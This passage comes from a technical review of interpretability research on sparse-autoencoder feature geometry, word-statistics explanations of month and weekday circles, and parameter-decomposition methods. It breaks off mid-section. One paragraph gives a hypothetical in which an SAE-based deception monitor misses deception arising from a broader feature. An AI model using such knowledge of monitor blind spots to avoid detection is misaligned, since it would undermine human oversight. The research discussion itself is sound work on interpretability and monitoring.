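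They first added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. In GPT-2, for example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", while the closest feature in an SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Other features made the reconstruction worse unless they also removed similar features from the smaller SAE. Some of these closely matched several features in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations of those features.

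Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each vector. The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini used descriptions of the parts to pick the original feature from five options and was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors.

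The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to learn combinations of features. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for three colours and three shapes. A blue square then activates two features at strength 1, for a total of 2 under the usual penalty. A single feature for blue squares, pointing halfway between the two directions, needs a strength of only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. A large dictionary therefore incurs a lower penalty with nine features for the combinations than with the six true ones, even if colour and shape are independent. Anders and colleagues found SAEs learning such combinations in small toy models in 2024.

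This produces geometry that the model's own features do not have. With $b$ for blue, $r$ for red, $s$ for square and $c$ for circle, the decoder vectors for the four combinations are

$$\frac{b+s}{\sqrt2},\quad \frac{b+c}{\sqrt2},\quad \frac{r+s}{\sqrt2},\quad \frac{r+c}{\sqrt2}.$$

A blue square has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with both a blue circle and a red square, so the vectors form clusters by colour and by shape. The step from blue circle to blue square also equals the step from red circle to red square, so the four vectors form a parallelogram, even though all the original directions are perpendicular. Clusters and parallelograms among decoder vectors are therefore not enough to show that the model arranges its features in any special way.

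Li and colleagues failed to find clear parallelograms, which suggests that real dictionaries do not combine features so neatly. One possible reason is that the parts of a vector can include irrelevant properties, such as a word's first letter. For example, one part of Leask and colleagues' rugby feature represents words that start with R.

### SAEs on random networks

Bricken and colleagues had already found some describable features in a small model with scrambled weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on trained Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in new passages fit the description.

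Descriptions of features from random networks often scored about as well as those from trained networks, especially in the larger models. When each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, the scores fell close to chance. An SAE can therefore find features that are easy to describe even in a random network, as long as the same token always gets the same starting vector.

Features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens. Features that respond to the same idea expressed in many different words could therefore be evidence of learned computation, but good descriptions and good reconstruction are not.

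Heap and colleagues compared scores rather than positions, but their work exposes a weakness in the evidence from geometry. One of their random networks kept its trained token vectors. A random matrix roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so any clusters among the token vectors would reappear in later, untrained layers. Li and colleagues compared their lobes with random positions, which is an easier test to pass. Repeating their analysis on a network with trained token vectors and random layers would show how much of the lobe structure comes from training the later layers.

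Some measures do separate trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses one SAE for a layer's input and another for its output, and measures how much each output feature changes when an input feature changes. Most of these effects are close to zero in trained networks, but they are always much less sparse in random ones. The difference also appears with ordinary SAEs. How features affect one another seems to be a better sign of learning than whether people can describe them.

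### Shattering, dilution and compact capture

When a model has a curve, the SAE must approximate it with straight directions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a May 2026 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes three outcomes.

In shattering, every point on the curve has its own feature. For temperature, this would mean one feature for each degree. In compact capture, a small set of features represents all the points, and the temperature determines how active each feature is. In dilution, each point activates a moderate number of features, some of which it shares with other points.

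Goodfire finds dilution in real networks. In Llama 3.1 8B, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve, and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the two features belong to the same scale.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report the underlying experiments in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They first mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. The SAE was best at compact capture when it could use about four features per input. With fewer features the shapes shattered, and with more they became diluted. The post places dilution between compact capture and shattering because it orders the three by how much the points share features, whereas the experiment varied how many features could fire at once.

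They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama. For each known curve, they picked the most useful features one at a time and measured how well these alone could rebuild it. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so no compact group of features had captured it. For example, some of the features for years follow the decade, while others fire on years with the same final digit.

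The curve remains in the reconstructed activations but is absent from the list of features. This is part of the answer to Mendel's question about what such a list leaves out. It would also explain why SAEs trained with different random seeds find different features, as they did on Engels and colleagues' artificial circle. Turning up a single feature pushes the activation off the curve, which would explain why doing so often has unreliable effects.

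Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that some of this splitting is unavoidable. Suppose a feature fills a region of a $d$-dimensional subspace at distance $t$ from the origin, and the SAE may use only $k < d$ directions for each input. To keep every error below a small $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

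directions, where $C$ does not depend on the error. For a two-dimensional feature with one active direction, halving the error doubles this bound. For a three-dimensional feature, it quadruples. If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ directions are enough.

However, the usual penalty favours extra directions even then, for the same reason as with the blue square. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for the $\lambda\|f\|_1$ penalty but not for SAEs with a hard limit on active features. Their alternative method learns whole subspaces. In Mistral 7B, they selected 77 ordinary SAE features that respond to month names but only 8 groups from the new method, and the main group contained the full ring in calendar order. On GPT-2, the new method reconstructed activations less accurately than an ordinary SAE of matched size.

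Extra features on a curve could also prevent an SAE from learning rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many dictionary entries to spend on each feature of the model. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that spending $n$ entries on a feature lowers its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta > \alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as

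$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times larger would find about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common curve took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. In their experiments, an SAE could use dozens of entries on a circle of fixed radius, but extra entries soon stopped helping when the points also varied in distance from the centre. Points on the weekday circles vary in this way, so the effect may be mild in practice.

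The type of SAE also affects the shapes it finds, so a boundary between two features can reflect the SAE's design. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), SAEs that use ReLU work best when flat boundaries can separate the concepts. SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations (top-$k$ SAEs) assume that concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues found that top-$k$ SAEs divided the weekday circle by angle, while SAEs with the usual penalty divided it with straight cuts.

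### Regularities that survive the controls

The evidence that a curve is part of the model itself is strongest for the character-count curve, because it appears without a dictionary, editing it changes the output, and specific attention weights rotate it. The circles for days and months in Mistral meet the first two criteria, as do other continuous concepts in Llama. Bhalla and colleagues found curves there in average activations for age, temperature and colour, and moving an activation gradually along some of them changed the output smoothly.

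It is less clear how common such curves are. Bhalla and colleagues call them ubiquitous, but they chose concepts that vary continuously and wrote sentences in which little else changed. Their results do weaken the earlier evidence that curves are rare. Engels and colleagues had searched for curves by grouping features with similar decoder vectors. When Bhalla and colleagues tested this method, it failed to group the features for colours, days and temperature. Features that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Grouping features that fire together worked better, particularly with a model that separates direct links between two features from links that run through others. With this model they also found an unexpected curve for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the comparison covered only three features for each of three concepts, and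 Engels and colleagues found the opposite in their search, so neither method gives a reliable count yet.

Chance cannot explain the broad lobes, but combined features and clusters already present in the token vectors might. The evidence for hierarchies supports an order from coarse to fine better than it supports exact right angles. The evidence for parallelograms is the weakest, because they are clear only after a projection that uses the answers. The SAE causes at least part of the spectrum's steepness.

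## Whether correlations in the data explain the geometry, 2025 to 2026

One reply to Mendel's argument is that the geometry may follow from superposition and the statistics of text. "Monday" and "Tuesday" often appear in the same passages, so a network short of space might place their directions close together because the overlap is useful. This was a conjecture in 2024. Several papers have since developed it, some by training small networks and some mathematically.

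### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues kept the 2022 toy model, which compresses a list of features into $m$ dimensions and rebuilds it with a ReLU, but replaced the artificial features with words. They used the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words, in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word appears there and 0 otherwise. They trained on about 1.6 million inputs. The setup assumes that each word is one feature, so the true features are known, and the correlations between them come from real text.

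In the 2022 experiments, overlap between features was mostly harmful, but it can help when features occur together. Suppose two words always appear together and share one dimension, each with a direction of length $1/\sqrt2$. When both are present, the compressed number is $\sqrt2$ and each output is 1, which is correct. Half of each output comes from the word itself and half is interference from its partner. If one word appeared alone, both outputs would be 0.5, when they should be 1 for the word that is present and 0 for the other.

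The same thing happens on a larger scale when many features vary together along a few shared directions. Without a ReLU, the best possible network projects its input onto the $m$ principal components of the data. If the data lie entirely within those components, the projection leaves every input unchanged, so signal and interference must add up to the correct value:

$$\|W_i\|^2 f_i + \text{interference}_i = f_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{interference}_i = (1-\|W_i\|^2)\,f_i$$

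Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ minus its average. The interference is a positive multiple of the signal, so it adds back the part of the signal that is missing because the feature's own direction is short.

This solution also needs smaller weights. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature it stores, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. For the projection, the sum is only $m$. Small $m$ and weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, should therefore both favour helpful interference.

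Prieto and colleagues first checked this on 12 artificial features whose correlations run in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear network does. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, every feature had its own dimension.

The networks trained on Wikipedia text behaved similarly. At 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clear clusters for categories such as sports and proper names. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but became clear again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months lay on a circle in order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. A decoder without a ReLU could recover the months almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$), although no two of their directions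 were at right angles.

Both ways of handling interference can apply to a single word. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the real passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

Even words that the network reconstructed badly ($R^2$ below 0.3) formed clusters by topic. A word's position can therefore reflect an estimate based on the words it usually appears with, so an orderly arrangement of features does not show that the network stores each one accurately.

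The main limitation of this evidence is that the network only has to recover which words were present. It can therefore learn only their co-occurrence, whereas a language model also uses word order to predict the next token. A small transformer also produced clusters and a circle of months, but Prieto and colleagues had trained it to list the words seen so far, which is nearly the same task. They also tied the decoder to the encoder and have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

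### How a table of similarities becomes a circle

The step from correlations to a circle needs only a little algebra. Suppose the similarity between two weekdays depends only on how far apart they are: 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for adjacent days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Since the week wraps around, Sunday is adjacent to Monday. The full table is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}
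1&0.6&0.3&0.1&0.1&0.3&0.6\\
0.6&1&0.6&0.3&0.1&0.1&0.3\\
0.3&0.6&1&0.6&0.3&0.1&0.1\\
0.1&0.3&0.6&1&0.6&0.3&0.1\\
0.1&0.1&0.3&0.6&1&0.6&0.3\\
0.3&0.1&0.1&0.3&0.6&1&0.6\\
0.6&0.3&0.1&0.1&0.3&0.6&1
\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, which makes the matrix circulant. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. To see why, give day $j$ the value $\cos(\theta j)$ with $\theta = 2\pi k/7$, so that the wave completes $k$ cycles in a week. The two days at distance $d$ from day $j$ together contribute

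$$\cos\theta(j+d)+\cos\theta(j-d)=2\cos(\theta d)\cos(\theta j).$$

This is the wave's own value at day $j$ times a number that is the same for every day. Multiplying the wave by $S$ therefore only rescales it, by

$$\lambda_k = 1+2\left[0.6\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}+0.3\cos\tfrac{4\pi k}{7}+0.1\cos\tfrac{6\pi k}{7}\right].$$

The same holds for sine waves, so every eigenvalue except the first occurs twice:

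| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2 |

Vectors whose dot products equal this table have the eigenvectors as coordinates, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first coordinate is the same for every day and disappears when the average is subtracted. The next two place day $j$ at

$$0.64\,\bigl(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\bigr),$$

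which is a circle with the days in calendar order. It accounts for 72% of the variation that remains. The slowest wave comes first because similarity falls steadily with distance.

The circle also shows how much of a day's reading can come from the other days. If a network projected onto this plane alone, each day's direction would have a squared length of 2/7. For data that lie in the plane, the other six days would then supply the remaining 5/7 of each day's reading.

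The calculation uses no information about what the days mean, so the order must come from the table. Swapping the labels "Tuesday" and "Friday" makes Monday's similarity to Friday 0.6 and its similarity to Tuesday 0.1. The eigenvalues stay the same and the points still form a circle, but the order becomes Monday, Friday, Wednesday, Thursday, Tuesday, Saturday, Sunday. Shuffling the 21 similarities themselves would generally destroy both the circle and the order.

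### Symmetry in real text

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply this reasoning to measured word counts. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. The similarity of the two words is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

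which is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often and −2 if they never do. Earlier work had shown that simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this table.

In 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, the similarity of two months depends mainly on the time between them and falls off roughly exponentially. Karkada and colleagues prove that the month vectors must then consist of waves. The wave that completes $n$ cycles a year has the strength

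$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the similarity falls, with the year running from −1 to 1. If $\sigma$ is 1, the second wave is about half as strong as the first and the third about a third as strong.

The theory also covers sequences that do not wrap around. For the years from 1700 to 2020, it predicts an open curve with ripples from the faster waves. Plotting any two of the waves against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by two oscillations at different frequencies. The Wikipedia vectors for years follow such curves, with kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that those years break the symmetry. For places, the theory predicts that the leading directions vary slowly across the map, as they do for American states. It also explains why a linear probe can recover a year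 or a location from the vectors, since a few slow waves can approximate a straight line.

The vectors in these tests come directly from the eigenvectors of the Wikipedia table, so the tests check little more than whether the table is symmetric. The comparison with Gemma 2 2B is more informative, because that model learned next-token prediction from other data. Its activations for months and years have shapes close to the predicted ones. Some exceptions come from how the model splits text into tokens. For example, years that end in the same digits have unusually similar activations.

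Karkada and colleagues also set the similarity between every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and recomputed 1,000-dimensional vectors for the whole vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more with December than with August, and these words supply the missing information. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

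The reply to Mendel therefore no longer depends on the months occurring together. They only need to occur with words that share the same hidden variable, the time of year. This may also partly explain why grouping SAE features by how often they fired together failed to find the circles, since that method uses only direct co-occurrence.

The theory has known gaps. It predicts the relative strengths of the waves better than their absolute sizes, because it assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues when the real one has many. "May" sits off the circle in the word vectors because it is also a verb. In the language model, it moves to its place on the circle once the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The theory cannot describe that change because it covers only fixed word vectors.

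### Other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from cyclic symmetry to any group, meaning a set of transformations, such as shifts, reflections or rotations, that can be combined and undone. If the similarities stay the same when a group acts on the words, the group determines which shapes are possible, and the text determines only how strong each shape is.

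For the months, the average similarity at each distance predicted the individual similarities with an $R^2$ of 0.87. The predicted positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual positions, compared with 0.35 when Storan and colleagues shuffled the labels.

Their second case is Bach's 371 chorales, in which they counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near one another. The similarity between two chords barely changes when both move up or down by the same interval, or when a reflection exchanges major and minor. A table with these symmetries has 19 free numbers instead of 300, yet it accounts for 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The strongest wave completes five cycles per octave, which places chords seven semitones apart next to each other, in the arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths.

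The third case is a sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found in language models when they asked the models about stars and constellations. On a sphere, spherical harmonics take the place of waves. The three that vary most slowly give an object's position, and the theory predicts five more that vary faster. Storan and colleagues found these five in Mistral Large 2, where the cosine similarity with the predicted values was 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects.

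This confirms a prediction that the original discovery had not suggested, but it is weaker evidence about the role of text. Storan and colleagues tested for symmetry in the language model using the similarities between its activations, so they derived one property of the activations from another. They also looked for the sphere in the text of four astronomy books and found a weaker version (0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects). However, they had chosen those four from 24 because word co-occurrence in them already correlated with positions in the sky. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such correlation. They argue that a large model could have been trained on enough stargazing guides to learn the sphere, which is plausible but untested.

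Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from distances between concepts rather than text statistics. They treat a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates. If the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby values depends only on this distance, the length of any path along the curve these representations form is proportional to the distance between the values. GPT-2's activations for twentieth-century years fit this well, since their order along the curve has a rank correlation above 0.99 with the true order.

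Modell and colleagues also point out that the weekday and month circles in Mistral bend into a third dimension, which the usual flat plots don't show. They suggest that the bending is useful because the next layer can use only weighted sums of the coordinates, and a curve that passes through more dimensions lets such sums express more functions of the weekday or month. In the symmetry account, the bend is the next wave, like the one with eigenvalue 0.32 in the weekday example. The two explanations are compatible, but only the symmetry account predicts the form of the bend from measurements of text.

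### What the model computes with the shape

A shape that comes from text statistics may or may not take part in a computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". The model represents the months in a circle, but it answers by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converting 14 into February, rather than by rotating August halfway round the circle.

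To find where this happens, they looked for small subspaces in which swapping the contents between two prompts changes the answer predictably. At the last token of the prompt, the MLP of layer 18 combines the original month with the number of months to add. The circle is present at the original month's token in every layer, but at the last token a probe cannot reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the sum is complete.

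Feucht and colleagues then copied the result from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. In more than 60% of cases the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. The copied result was also different for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. Copying in the other direction worked too, and the result of "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February".

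Geometry still matters here, but it is the geometry of numbers. At layer 18, the model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, whether the task involves months, weekdays or hours. Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, take part in all of these tasks. When Feucht and colleagues moved the sum along these circles, the answers shifted as predicted. However, they had to make the edit ten times stronger than the natural signal, so the circles may not carry all the information.

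Engels and colleagues had changed Mistral's and Llama 3's answers by moving the day around the weekday circle. That result is compatible with this one if the model uses the circle to identify the day and then turns the day into a number, because moving the day around the circle would still change the answer. The calendar order in Llama 3.1 8B may therefore be a by-product of the training text, and this calculation may not need it.

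In other cases the computation produces the shape. Prieto and colleagues trained one small network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to predict the direction from one American city to another. No pair of inputs appeared more than once, so there were no correlations to learn, yet the first network formed circles and the second formed a map. The addition network was still 94% accurate when they kept only the directions for these circles, and its accuracy fell to 3% when they removed only those directions. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-size model, is a similar case because attention heads rotate it to compare two counts.

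### Which version of the hypothesis survives

The strong version of superposition, which says that any nearly perpendicular placement of features works equally well, is false. The middle version, which says that only the total interference on a feature matters and not its source, is also false. In the word networks, interference from "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", and the same amount from an unrelated word would not. These networks are small, but the character-count curve supports the same conclusion for a production language model. The weekday circle, the example that began the dispute, is weaker evidence than the word networks or the curve, because models may not need the order of the days.

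The weak version, which says only that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, remains possible. Prieto and colleagues obtained a circle by compressing features that each have a single direction, so a circle does not show that a network doesn't use such features. But they see a problem with directions that encode a value, such as a cosine or a coordinate. Doubling the activation of "Arabic script" plausibly means more of the same property, but doubling a cosine of 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle. This counts against reading every activation as the strength of a property.

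Mendel was therefore right about the hypothesis as people commonly understood it in 2024. The weak version allows the circle but predicts it only when combined with facts about the data or the task. This is closest to the second of his three outcomes, in which another theory supplements superposition.

That further theory may explain the geometry or only restate it. Scherlis objected that a table of cosine similarities between a model's own features only restates it, and the analysis of the star sphere in Mistral Large 2 comes close to doing the same. Researchers can measure a table of word counts, by contrast, without examining the model's internals, and the counts could have failed to match the geometry. The word counts therefore give a cause, though so far the evidence for language models is a resemblance between shapes. Researchers could test this directly by replacing each month name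 in the training text with a random one and checking that the trained model has no circle.

Even if the statistics of text cause the geometry, they don't yet provide the compact description that Mendel asked for, because a full table of word counts is no easier to understand than the weights. Symmetry makes the description shorter. It reduces the 21 similarities between weekdays to three distinct values and the 66 between months to six, and a person can understand why those values produce a circle. But Storan and colleagues expect many families of words to have no such symmetry. For those families, the statistics may well explain where the features are, but nobody has a description of the arrangement that is much simpler than the table.

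## Splitting weights into components in small networks, late 2024 to 2025

Whether a model uses an arrangement of features depends on the weights that read those features. By late 2024, some researchers also doubted that SAE features were part of the model at all, so they returned to studying the weights.

In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim asks for features that are a property of a model's weights, so that a person could recognise them without the full dataset. The 2022 toy models meet this condition because each feature has its own column in the weight matrix. For language models, he proposes testing this by giving someone five real SAE features and five made-up ones with similar properties, then asking them to pick out the real ones using at most one prompt.

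Heimersheim worries that an SAE may find features of the text and not of the model. If a language model was never trained on Wikipedia, an SAE trained on its activations for text that includes Wikipedia would probably still learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation format, even though the model has no direction dedicated to it. This could matter for monitoring. For example, an SAE might find a "strategic deception" feature in a model that plays the board game Risk, when the deception actually comes from a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor based on the SAE feature would then miss deception from the same source in other settings. Both cases are hypothetical, but SAEs do produce describable features even on networks with random weights. Heimersheim adds that training the SAE on the model's own training data would not rule out the problem, because a concept can be common in the data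 without the model using it.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) raise the more practical objection that even good features explain a layer only together with the connections between them, and that SAE training does nothing to limit the number of connections. With 1,000 features before a layer and 1,000 after it, there are a million possible connections. Making both dictionaries ten times larger raises that to 100 million for the same layer. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares studying activations to watching a program's variables as it runs without reading its source code.

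### Bilinear layers

The nonlinear function inside an ordinary MLP layer makes its weights hard to read directly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid this problem by changing the layer. (An earlier version of the idea appears in *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024).) Leaving out biases, a bilinear layer computes

$$y = P\bigl((Wx)\odot(Vx)\bigr),$$

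where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With $w_a$ and $v_a$ for row $a$ of $W$ and $V$, the output along any chosen direction $u$ is

$$u\cdot y = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_a (P^\top u)_a\, w_a v_a^\top.$$

$Q$ is a table of how strongly each pair of inputs contributes to $u$. Swapping its rows and columns doesn't change the result, so one can replace $Q$ with the average of the two versions, which has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1 and real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The output is then exactly

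$$u\cdot y = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue determines how much a match adds to or subtracts from the output. For a layer that multiplies two inputs, the formula gives

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

If only one input is active, the two terms cancel. If both are active with the same value, only the positive term remains, so the layer works like an AND gate.

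Pearce and colleagues found this structure in a six-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. One SAE feature fires on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its $Q$ has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). An input feature for negation or for negative words, on its own, activates both eigenvectors, and their contributions cancel, but the two features together activate the positive eigenvector. This lets the model change an expected "bad" to "good" after "not". These two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, though the researchers picked this example because it was clear.

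Bilinear layers train almost as well as SwiGLU, the gated layer in many current models. In a transformer with about 30 million parameters, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU. Converting an existing model is harder. Pearce and colleagues made TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, bilinear by fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens. Its loss was then about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy with the same extra training. The converted model is also a different network, so its weights do not directly explain the original.

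The method doesn't fully meet Heimersheim's condition either. In a shallow image classifier, the classes supply the output directions $u$, so no data has to be run through the network. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues take these directions from SAEs, which makes the method depend on the dataset again. But the weights can be used to check the SAE. When they trained an SAE sixteen times longer, the average correlation between its features and their two-eigenvector approximations rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error barely fell (0.17 to 0.15). The longer-trained SAE's features thus matched simple structure in the weights more closely, although SAE training uses only activations. Repeating the measurement on made-up directions would bring it close to Heimersheim's proposed test.

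The eigenvectors for each output are also perpendicular, the same restriction that makes the SVD miss overlapping mechanisms.

### Components that sum to the weights

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), works on existing architectures and has no such restriction. It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta$ and splits this into components:

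$$\theta \approx \sum_c P_c$$

A component can include weights from any layer. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across several layers, but they should form one vector. The network should need that vector only for inputs that involve the fact, so setting it to zero should change nothing on other inputs.

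APD trains the components to meet three criteria. They must add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them to process each input, and each should be simple, meaning it has low rank and involves few layers. The simplicity penalty raises each singular value of an active component to a power below 1 and sums the results. With a power of one half, singular values of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2, while 2 and 0 give about 1.41, so training favours lower rank.

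To select the components needed for an input, APD first runs the original network and computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the output. It combines these gradients with each component's entries to estimate how much the output depends on that component. APD then adds up the components with the highest estimates, runs the network with only these summed weights, and trains the components so that the output matches the original network's.

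The estimates can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes only small changes and removing a component is a large one. For example, when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradients are close to zero, even if removing a component would completely redirect that attention. Researchers also have to choose in advance how many components to keep, and the results are very sensitive to this number.

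Memory is an even bigger obstacle. Every component is as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components for a network with 100 million weights would require storing 100 billion numbers. In the worst case, memory use grows with the square of the number of weights. Braun and colleagues considered the method suitable only for toy models.

### Removing components in random combinations

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced most of this procedure. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one components:

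$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each component of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix takes 2,000 numbers to store, rather than a copy of the entire network. The number of components can exceed the rank of the matrix.

In place of gradient estimates, SPD gives each component a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every input $x$. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the component completely without changing the output, and 0.95 means that one can shrink it by up to 5%. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs, so a very small network learns to predict each component's importance from the strength of its reading, $v_c\cdot a$, where $a$ is the activation that enters the matrix. SPD then multiplies each component by a random mask:

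$$m_c = g_c(x) + \bigl(1-g_c(x)\bigr)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top,$$

where $r_c$ is a new random number between 0 and 1. The mask of a fully important component is always 1, while the mask of a fully unimportant one can be anything from 0 to 1.

Checking that the output stays the same when all the seemingly unimportant components are removed together is not enough, because some of them could still have large effects individually. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3, and the components are 3, 5 and −5. Removing both the 5 and the −5 leaves 3, so they look unused, but removing only the 5 leaves −2.

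With enough components, such cancellation could produce a decomposition unrelated to how the network works. Each training input could have its own made-up component that gives the right output only on that input, and one more component could cancel all the made-up ones and add the original weights. The components would sum to the original weights and each input would need only one of them, but they would be a list of memorised answers. Removing a random subset of the supposedly unimportant components exposes this, because the remaining ones no longer cancel out.

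Partly removing a component can reveal problems that removing it completely misses. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight of 1 and squares the result, and the weight is split into components of −1 and 2. Removing the 2 leaves a weight of −1, so the output is still $x^2$. If only half of the 2 is removed, the weight is 0 and the output becomes 0.

SPD therefore requires that the output stay the same for every combination of masks between $g_c$ and 1. There are infinitely many combinations, so training samples them at random, and one sample per step proved sufficient. The full loss is

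$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}}$ is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}$ measures how much the output changes when SPD applies random masks to every matrix at once, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}$ does the same for one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term penalises importance, because otherwise SPD could satisfy the other terms by giving every component an importance of 1 and never removing anything.

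### Five features in a 2 by 5 matrix

The pentagon from the 2022 toy model shows what this gains over the SVD. The network compresses five features into two numbers, and with directions of length 1 its weight matrix is

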